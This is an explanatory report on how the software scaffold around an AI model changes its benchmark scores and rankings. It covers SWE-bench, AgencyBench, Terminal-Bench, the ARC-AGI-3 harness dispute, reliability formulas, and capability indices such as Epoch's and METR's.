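Opus has the largest gap, 28 points, scoring 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. Many of the Claude models' runs in the two planning scaffolds crashed because the test software could not read an error code from Anthropic's servers. About 18% of Opus's Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater are missing for this and similar reasons. The gap would be 14 points if all the missing runs had failed and about 31 if they had all succeeded.

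The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the crashes did not affect Gemini, so the difference between its scores on those two scaffolds is much easier to interpret. Gemini scored 86.0% on Level 2 when it wrote the whole plan first and 75.2% with the three roles. This difference of 10.8 points is smaller than the headline figure.

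Small gaps in the table are little evidence that the scaffold matters, because chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst of three scores. If all three scaffolds had an 84% chance of success on each of the 159 Level 1 runs, their best and worst scores would typically differ by about five points. GPT-5.5's gap of four points is what one would expect if the scaffold made no difference. Because such a gap can't be negative, its confidence interval will nearly always exclude zero, which Starace treats as weak evidence of an effect.

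The model seemed to recover from errors more often with the planning scaffolds. Among Level 2 attempts in which a tool failed at least once, 38% still ended with a correct answer in ReAct, compared with 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. A reviewer may notice the error, or a written plan may keep the model on task, but the study tested neither explanation.

To save money, Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes the model plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in normal use. Starace had predicted that writing a plan first would help most on questions with attached files. The data did not support this, though only 16 questions had such files.

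### When models change places

Gaps can be larger when one scaffold suits the task badly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests models on nine agentic benchmarks, using a general-purpose scaffold alongside specialised ones. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% with the general one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. Epoch AI found smaller differences on the full benchmark, of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

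Changing the scaffold changed the scores greatly, but Sonnet 4.5 was 22 points ahead of GPT-5 with both scaffolds. A leaderboard that ran both models with the same scaffold would have put them in the same order, whichever scaffold it used.

In other cases, the order depends on the scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *AgencyBench*, a benchmark of long projects, such as programming a board game in several stages. They ran ten of its 32 scenarios in their own scaffold and in the kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for building agents.

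| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 44.6% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8% | 54.4% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.2 scores 6.6 points higher than Opus 4.5 in the researchers' scaffold but 17.8 points lower in Anthropic's kit. Opus scores 20.5 percentage points higher in Anthropic's kit than in the researchers' scaffold. The paper reports this gain as 20.5%, but the relative increase is 40%. There are only ten scenarios, so going from complete failure to full marks on two of them would account for almost the whole gain.

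A Claude model acted as the user and graded much of the work, which could have favoured output from Anthropic's kit. But GPT-5.2 scored lower in that kit than in the researchers' scaffold, so a general bias towards the kit's output is unlikely to explain Opus's gain.

Li and colleagues conclude that models do best in their makers' software. Their evidence is mostly one large gain, since GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit. The Terminal-Bench results that Guo and colleagues collected suggest the opposite. Opus 4.6 had its lowest score, 58.0%, with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest, 59.4%, with Google's Gemini CLI. Outside teams may have tuned their scaffolds to Terminal-Bench, while the companies build theirs for general use.

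Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. They ran each model in a minimal scaffold, an improved one, and a full one with checks and error recovery. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas the three models were 2.5 to 5 points apart within any one scaffold. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal scaffold with 55.0%, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one with 59.0%, and GLM-5.1 in the full one with 65.5%.

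The researchers count six reversals in nine comparisons between pairs of models. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one run out of 200. The researchers also chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and included a scaffold without retries or any way to shorten the history. These choices almost guaranteed that the scaffold would matter more than the model. All three models scored higher at both steps, from the minimal scaffold to the improved one and from the improved one to the full one, which is better evidence that the scaffold matters.

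Small samples are an even greater problem in a comparison on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark and found that changing only the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 26.7 percentage points. They ran each combination of model and scaffold once on each of 15 tasks, so one task is worth 6.7 points and the largest gap is four tasks.

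A model with a 50% chance of success on every task would typically show a gap of about 27 points between the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds, purely by chance. The largest observed gap is no bigger than that. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another, but this could also be chance, and the researchers say none of the differences is significant.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

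A statistical test rejected Starace's prediction that the gaps between scaffolds would be smaller for more capable models. The prediction was reasonable, because a strong model can notice that a file is incomplete, repeat a failed command or write itself a reminder, so it should need less help from the software around it.

With crashed runs excluded, the gap between scaffolds on Level 1 is smaller for more capable Claude models, falling from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The Level 2 gaps show no such trend, at 26, 22 and 28 points. One plausible explanation is that Level 1 is so easy for Opus that it seldom fails even with a poor scaffold. If so, the gap on today's tasks will close as models improve but reappear on harder tasks.

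Guo and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in public scaffolds. The narrower range does not establish that scaffolds matter less for newer models, because both ranges mix different models and, as Guo and colleagues caution, their table is not a controlled experiment.

The 33.6% entry is dated 20 June 2024, and the other scores probably come from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from that October. Without the 33.6% entry, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the range for Opus. In the Opus row, the 73.2% score comes from Opus 4 and the higher scores from Opus 4.5.

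GPT-4o and Opus 4 make a better comparison. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, a difference of 15.6 points. Scores for Opus 4, the newer model, varied less, from 67.6% to 73.2%, a difference of 5.6 points, though the table has only two scaffolds for it.

Opus 4 also had less room to improve, because faulty tasks cap scores on the benchmark at about 84%. GPT-4o's better scaffold removed 26% of its avoidable failures (those not caused by faulty tasks), and Opus 4's removed 35%. By this measure, Opus 4 depended on the scaffold at least as much as the older GPT-4o.

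On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where scores were further from the maximum, the gaps between scaffolds did not shrink even in points. Scores ranged over 15.7 points for GPT-5, 13.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.4 for Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median range was 13.6 points, and 14 models had a range of 10 or more. However, a model's range tends to grow as people test it in more scaffolds, and they may test popular new models in more of them.

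Scores still depend heavily on the model. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, GPT-5 scored 35.2% on Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%, a larger difference than any of these scaffold changes produced. Simple scaffolds can also work well. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, less than a point below the score of a much larger system.

Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked agents to convert data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format, with three runs per paper. Switching scaffolds lowered the GPT model's score but had no significant effect on the Opus model's. With only 24 runs per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect on Opus. Newer models and better instructions both helped significantly.

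The evidence does not show that models in general are becoming less dependent on the scaffold. The clearest cases of small gaps between scaffolds involve tasks the model could already do or scores close to the benchmark's ceiling.

### Splitting the variation in scores

The Sonnet and GPT-5 scores on the leaderboard and the Opus and GPT-5.2 scores on AgencyBench all changed with the scaffold, but which model scored higher changed only on AgencyBench. Variance decomposition distinguishes these cases by dividing the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the scaffold, and an interaction, which is how much better or worse particular models do in particular scaffolds. A scaffold that lowers every model's score equally does not affect the ranking, so a change in ranking must come from the interaction.

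Let V be the variance between models, averaged over all suitable scaffolds, and W the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold. If an evaluator has unlimited tasks and averages each model's results over k scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

reliability = V / (V + W/k)

Suppose V and W are both 4. With one scaffold, reliability is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. With four scaffolds, the interaction partly averages out and reliability rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take nine scaffolds.

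Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a fuller version of this formula for tests with a limited number of tasks n:

reliability = V / (V + T/n + W/k + E/(nk))

T is the variance due to different models being good at different tasks, and E is the remaining variation. As n grows, the terms with T and E approach zero, leaving the simple formula. In the statistical model, which uses the log-odds of success, E is about 3.3. If T is 2 and the test has 50 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability in the example is 0.49. With infinitely many tasks, it would rise only to 0.50.

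The researchers applied this method to nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They found that adding unlimited tasks would increase the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems of model and scaffold, so a leaderboard that is excellent at identifying the best system can still be poor at identifying the best model.

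Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well the model scores from one scaffold agree with those from another on the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = (V + T/n) / (V + T/n + W + E/n)

With unlimited tasks this becomes V/(V + W), the reliability of a ranking from a single scaffold, which is 0.5 in the example. If the effects follow normal distributions, the chance that two randomly chosen models swap places when the scaffold changes is arccos(r)/π, where r is the inter-scaffold reliability. When r is 0.5, one pair in three would swap.

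The lowest estimate was 0.151, on Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use real websites. That corresponds to swaps in about 45% of pairs, where 50% would mean that the two rankings are unrelated. The highest was 0.852, or swaps in about 18% of pairs, on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web (swaps in 30% to 50% of pairs) and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard (10% to 28%).

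The intervals are wide because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so any estimate of the interaction between model and scaffold depends almost entirely on the statistical assumptions. Online-Mind2Web has better coverage, with ten of its 13 models run in both scaffolds.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared. A group that includes very weak and very strong models has a large V, and its ranking will stay the same under most changes of scaffold. The three models that Zhang, Xu and colleagues selected for their similar scores have a small V, so their change in order is unsurprising. Leaderboard readers focus mostly on differences among a few leading models, where V is smallest.

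### What a failure shows

A capability test is usually meant to show whether a model can do something at all. One genuine success in any scaffold is enough to show that it can. A model that fails in one scaffold might still succeed with another tool, a larger budget or a better way of keeping notes. The score from a single scaffold is therefore a lower bound on what good elicitation could achieve, apart from chance and grading errors.

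According to Starace, METR treats its published estimates as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. Starace also cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with extensive elicitation. The lower figure is close to the score from June 2024, so part of the gap may again come from differences between versions of the model.

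This matters most for safety tests that rely on low scores. If Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6 only in its standard scaffold, it would have concluded that the model fell short of one of its thresholds for optimising code. A developer that cites a low score as reassurance therefore needs to show that it tried hard to raise the score.

A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability, even if it can't prove this because a better scaffold might succeed. Failures with several different scaffolds are stronger evidence. If an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a scaffold would reveal it 60% of the time if it exists, the chance falls to 29% after one failure and to 6% after three independent failures. The calculation does not hold if the scaffolds share a flaw, such as cutting off long files.

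A scaffold can also do too much of the task. With the trade-data scaffold, a program without a language model did almost as well as the leading models. Success with that scaffold therefore shows that the system can collect the records, but not that the model can. Evaluators who keep adding software to raise a score have to check that the model still makes the decisions they want to test.

For a safety assessment, the relevant scaffolds are those that users or attackers could plausibly build with the time and money they are likely to have. This standard is narrower and more testable than one that covers every possible scaffold. Under it, a result can become outdated even if the model does not change, because people publish better scaffolds after the model is released.

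### Proposals for disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agentic score to come with a "Harness Card", a structured description of the scaffold. It would cover the computing environment and its limits, tools, context handling, rules for retrying and stopping, logs, output checks, and permissions. For claims about models, they recommend testing at least two models in each of two scaffolds and reporting whether the models' ranking changes between scaffolds.

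Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose a "validity card" that would state what kind of claim a benchmark score can support. A score would count as a measure of a model's ability only if the grader distinguishes correct from incorrect work and the model makes the relevant decisions itself. Otherwise it would measure the whole system, or only whether the output has the right form. By these criteria, τ-bench measures the whole system, because its grader works but its results depend on an uncontrolled choice of scaffold.

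Evaluators could instead use one standard scaffold for every model, which makes comparisons cheaper and prevents a company from gaining an advantage through better software. But the ranking then depends on which scaffold becomes the standard. On AgencyBench, Opus 4.5 would have ranked first with Anthropic's kit as the standard, and GPT-5.2 would have ranked first with OpenAI's.

Disclosure also has weaknesses. Companies have reasons to keep the details of their scaffolds secret, since they compete partly through them. A developer could also try 20 scaffolds and publish a complete card for only the best one, so the score would be partly luck. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent such selection. It would help if developers also reported how many scaffolds they tried and which tasks they tuned them on.

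Some people object that separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's is artificial, because customers use complete systems and don't care which part produces the results. This is right for a company that buys a finished coding assistant. Hardy and colleagues found high reliability for complete systems, which suggests that existing leaderboards are fairly useful to such a buyer, provided that the product has the scaffold and settings that the evaluator tested.

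Many customers, however, buy access to a model and build their own software around it. For them, a score from the developer's private scaffold can be badly misleading, and results from several public scaffolds would be more useful. Even buyers of finished products need to know how much computation went into a score. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold that raised Opus 4.6's score from 62.9% to 76.4% fed the model more than nine times as much text in a typical run as the lower-scoring scaffold did.

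## The dispute over how to run models on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, the same model can fall well short of the human reference with one scaffold and match it with another. Disagreement over which scaffold to use began when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation was publishing two very different scores for the same model.

### The launch rules

At first, the official leaderboard allowed no custom scaffolds. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools, though *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company could run tools on its own servers undetected. The prompt told the model to win the game and said that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize had argued in November 2025 that companies' self-reported scores can't be compared because companies use different prompts and select different tasks.

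Even this arrangement uses a scaffold, though the launch rule gave every model the same minimal one. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes software that either looks for the name of a move in the model's reply or accepts a structured reply with exactly one move. If the structured reply is invalid, the software requests another.

The foundation wanted to exclude scores that partly reflect people's work in preparing a system for the test. A scaffold's makers might use their knowledge of the particular games. As an extreme example, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Makers might also include advice that helps with ARC-AGI-3 games in general, or train a model on thousands of imitation games. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a general AI system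 should manage without hand-made help. Results from custom scaffolds went on a separate community leaderboard, where teams report their own scores.

The foundation supported its rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this scaffold and 97.1% with it. On the game bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

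The paper concludes that such scaffolds work only on games their makers have seen, and The Decoder described tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one. But the researchers had worked with only three games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. Unless they knew tr87 from elsewhere, the scaffold succeeded on one new game, tr87, and failed on another, bp35.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds don't transfer to new games. It is much stronger evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, and that the near-zero scores at launch had some other cause.

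### What the official set-up discarded

In July, OpenAI attributed its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the official test to the set-up. After examining some of the runs, the company found that the set-up was removing two things the model needed.

The first was private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it replies. Suppose that on its tenth move a model works out that a shrinking bar is its fuel, that the exit opens only when a key has the right shape, and that it should turn the key twice and then go up. It sends the move "left" with a short note, and the set-up then deletes the reasoning. On the eleventh move, the model receives the earlier grids, its moves and the note, but not the plan or the reasons for it. It has to work out the game again and may reach a different conclusion and turn back.

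The second loss came later in a run, when the history exceeded 175,000 characters and the set-up dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 cells, or 4,096 characters at one per cell, so the model could see at most about 42 grids. People need around 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33 alone. By the end of such a level, a model that used as many moves as a person would no longer see the start of the level or the easy early levels that introduce the rules.

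OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue. Both features are available to outside developers through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote a sixth as much text, mostly because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move.

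The 25-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every game had ended at either 0% or 100%, which would make the averages as noisy as possible, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points. The model and games were the same in both conditions, so familiarity with the public games can't explain the gain by itself. But OpenAI didn't report a separate score for each setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The company also had an obvious interest in showing that the official score was too low.

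The result casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis of 160 failed runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed scores below 1% to the models' errors, but some of those errors may have come from the set-up. A model without access to its reasons for rejecting a comparison with Tetris is likely to try the comparison again. Lost memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because after OpenAI fixed both problems, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the company's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

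### Chollet's reply

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he allowed general API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, but ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

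The original test may also have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage, even though it used the same minimal scaffold for both companies' models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

Chollet's rule depends on why people built a feature, which can be hard to separate from what the feature does. Searching a record of past moves with code is useful for many tasks, but the Duke team built its scaffold while working on ARC-AGI-3 games. If a company added the same function to its API for general use, the rule would allow it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that this will happen with the best ideas. In December, Alexis Fox, lead author of the Duke work, and her co-authors won first place in the foundation's paper competition. According to Faisal, their approach gives a model its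 complete history and lets it search that history with code.

### Two scores for one model

In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only a model's visible notes from one move to the next, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps private reasoning and compacts the history. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

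| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
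| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, compares a run at maximum effort with one at high effort. When both runs use the same effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at maximum to 80.5 at low. With the Provider Adapter harness, scores varied by only 3.2 points across effort levels. That is less than the credit for two of the 55 games, so these results are weak evidence about which effort level is best.

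The last row suggests that preserving private reasoning explains only part of the Provider Adapter harness's effect. With reasoning effort at "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the harness still raised the score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from the way it kept the visible history of the game, but ARC Prize's table isn't enough to confirm this, because the harness turns on both features together.

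The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort. Across the public and semi-private games, they took less than a third as long as runs with the other harness. Both harnesses solved the game in 167 of 480 combinations of game and effort level, and in those the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A model uses more tokens when it has to reconstruct its understanding of a game repeatedly.

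All twelve runs nevertheless cost more than $10,000, the limit for a single run in the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. Applying the limit strictly would have excluded both of Astra's scores.

Later models show similar gaps. The Standard scores below come from Faisal. The other scores match or come from ARC Prize's own list of results, which doesn't include the harness used. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score is so far above its Standard score that it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter harness.

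| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads with one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other. Astra's lead is 2.3 points, little more than the credit for one game. The benchmark is saturated for these three models with the Provider Adapter harness, but their scores still span 31 points with the Standard harness. That spread is useful only if it reflects an ability that people want to measure.

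### Comparisons that mixed games or scaffolds

Several widely reported comparisons used scores from different set-ups. One compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the official minimal set-up. The Next Web, which had published this comparison, later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. Even that may overstate the progress between the two models if, as Chollet's reply implies, the July test used a poor configuration for Sol.

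ARC Prize ran both tests, although The Next Web also attributed the 99.9% result to OpenAI's software and the 62.7% result to ARC Prize's. The Provider Adapter harness calls features that OpenAI supplies, and it has since produced a score for Google's model too.

In July, a headline in The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5. The comparison was between Sol's 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings and Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games in the official set-up. In the official set-up, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If OpenAI's settings raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's score.

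That estimate is rough, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, but in its current testing policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two official scores fit the paper's account better.

Custom scaffolds raise the same problem. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a score of 20.54% for $774 with a scaffold that lets a model run code and improve its account of the game as it plays, compared with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best officially tested model at the end of June. Opus 4.8 was tested on the semi-private games, but outside teams normally have access only to the public ones, so the two scores probably differ in the games as well as the scaffold. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with an Nvidia scaffold, but doesn't say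 on which set of games.

### Which score belongs to the model?

The case for the Provider Adapter score is that the model produced the stored observations, reasoning and moves itself, without being told how the games work. OpenAI also trains its models to continue with their earlier reasoning in view, so deleting it tests them in a condition they were not trained for. Success in any scaffold shows an ability, so a score of 99.9% on hidden games is clear evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind.

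The case for the Standard score is that it gives every company's model the same interface. Provider features differ, outsiders can't inspect them, and even a good model can't benefit from them if its developer doesn't offer them. ARC Prize also notes that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game. Astra could have written better notes, and a more capable system presumably would.

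The secrecy of the stored reasoning is a weaker objection than it seems, because outsiders cannot inspect a company's servers with the Standard harness either, and the company could run hidden tools there. The Next Web objects that an assembled system achieved the 99.9% score, while OpenAI sells a model. But it also notes that any developer can use the same documented features, so a customer can buy nearly everything that produced the score.

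### A person without their notes

ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, which seems to favour the Standard harness, but they could remember from one move to the next what they were trying and why.

ARC Prize's human reference comes from people who played the whole game themselves. A closer human equivalent of the official July set-up would be a relay in which a different person makes each move, seeing only the recent grids, the list of moves and any short notes the others left. Even if everyone in the relay were as capable as the original testers, the team would waste moves because each new player would have to reconstruct the plan. Its score would measure both how well people learn a game and how well they brief a stranger.

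If a person plays the game using only notes they wrote themselves, the result is still theirs, but if someone who has studied the games gives them a page of tips, part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the tips. This is essentially Chollet's distinction, and it supports counting stored reasoning as part of the model.

The Provider Adapter harness also gives models an advantage over the human testers, who did not have a word-for-word record of their earlier thoughts and would probably have used fewer moves with one. The human conditions therefore lie between the two harnesses, probably closer to the Provider Adapter harness, because losing the plan after every move is a greater handicap than forgetting some details.

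Running every model under the same rules can also be unfair. If a harness keeps only a model's visible notes, a model that reasons mostly out of view loses much more of its thinking than one that writes its reasoning down. GPT-6.2 Astra's results with the Standard harness are consistent with this, since it scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as at low effort. The 31-point spread among Fable 5.2, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon may therefore partly reflect how much of their thinking they put into visible notes.

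The launch prompt told models that their reply would carry over, but not that they would lose their private reasoning. A person who knew they were about to lose their memory would write more down. ARC Prize could test whether models would too by running the Standard harness with and without an explicit warning. If the warning closed much of the gap, the lower scores would mostly reflect a misunderstanding about the test. Otherwise, they would suggest a weakness in deciding what to write down.

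## Scales that combine many tasks

When a benchmark is saturated, as ARC-AGI-3 is for the leading models with the Provider Adapter harness, a harder one can replace it, but scores on the new test won't show how far models have come since the old one. Two projects try to solve this problem by putting results from many tasks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. Both borrow from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing tests.

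### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each item is. In a common version, the chance that a model solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the slope. The slope determines how sharply the chance of success changes around the point where ability equals difficulty.

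Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and the slope is 1. The model has a 50% chance of solving an item of difficulty 2, a 73% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. With a slope of 3, the chances at difficulties 1 and 3 become 95% and 5%.

A model's estimated ability is the value of θ that makes its answers most likely. Suppose four items have difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all have a slope of 1. When the slopes are equal, the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of solved items equals the actual number. A model that solves two of the four gets an estimate of 1.5, and one that solves three gets 2.9.

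A model that solves all four tasks has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability θ always makes four successes more likely. The chance of four successes is 82% at θ = 5 and 99.9% at θ = 10.

Statisticians can get a finite estimate with regularisation, which penalises extreme values. One way is to assume in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution centred on 0. The model with four successes gets an ability of 3.2 if the assumed standard deviation is 2, but 6.2 if it is 10, so the estimate depends heavily on the standard deviation chosen.

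A test can lose precision before a model solves every item. An item is most informative when the model has a near 50% chance of solving it. One such item improves the estimate of the model's ability as much as 25 items that the model has a 99% chance of solving. A long test can therefore measure a strong model poorly if nearly all of its items are easy for that model.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

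Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the items in a benchmark are similarly hard.

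We can compare the difficulty of two benchmarks using models tested on both. Suppose both slopes are 1, and a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. By the formula, the model's capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is three units harder.

A later model tested only on the new benchmark, with a score of 73%, has an ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is three units harder than the old one, so the model is four units above the old benchmark's difficulty. An early model that scored 50% on the old benchmark, and was tested on nothing else, has an ability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. The two models are therefore four units apart, although they have no test in common. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so several models are needed to link each pair of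 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores, with some regularisation. The fit did not use the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 index points.

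An index value means little on its own, so Epoch AI converts it into the scores a model at that level should get on each benchmark. The table below shows the index for some well-known models. Epoch AI recalculates the values as it adds data, so they differ slightly between editions. The values for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, which reports Epoch AI's results.

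| Model | Release | Index | Epoch AI's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 159 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 167 | |

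The best score rose by about 41 points in three and a half years. Epoch AI puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't use reasoning. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

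The index can rank models, but a value of 167 is hard to picture. METR instead bases its scale on how long tasks take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

One of the longer tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the full version has a 3,000-word specification and took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

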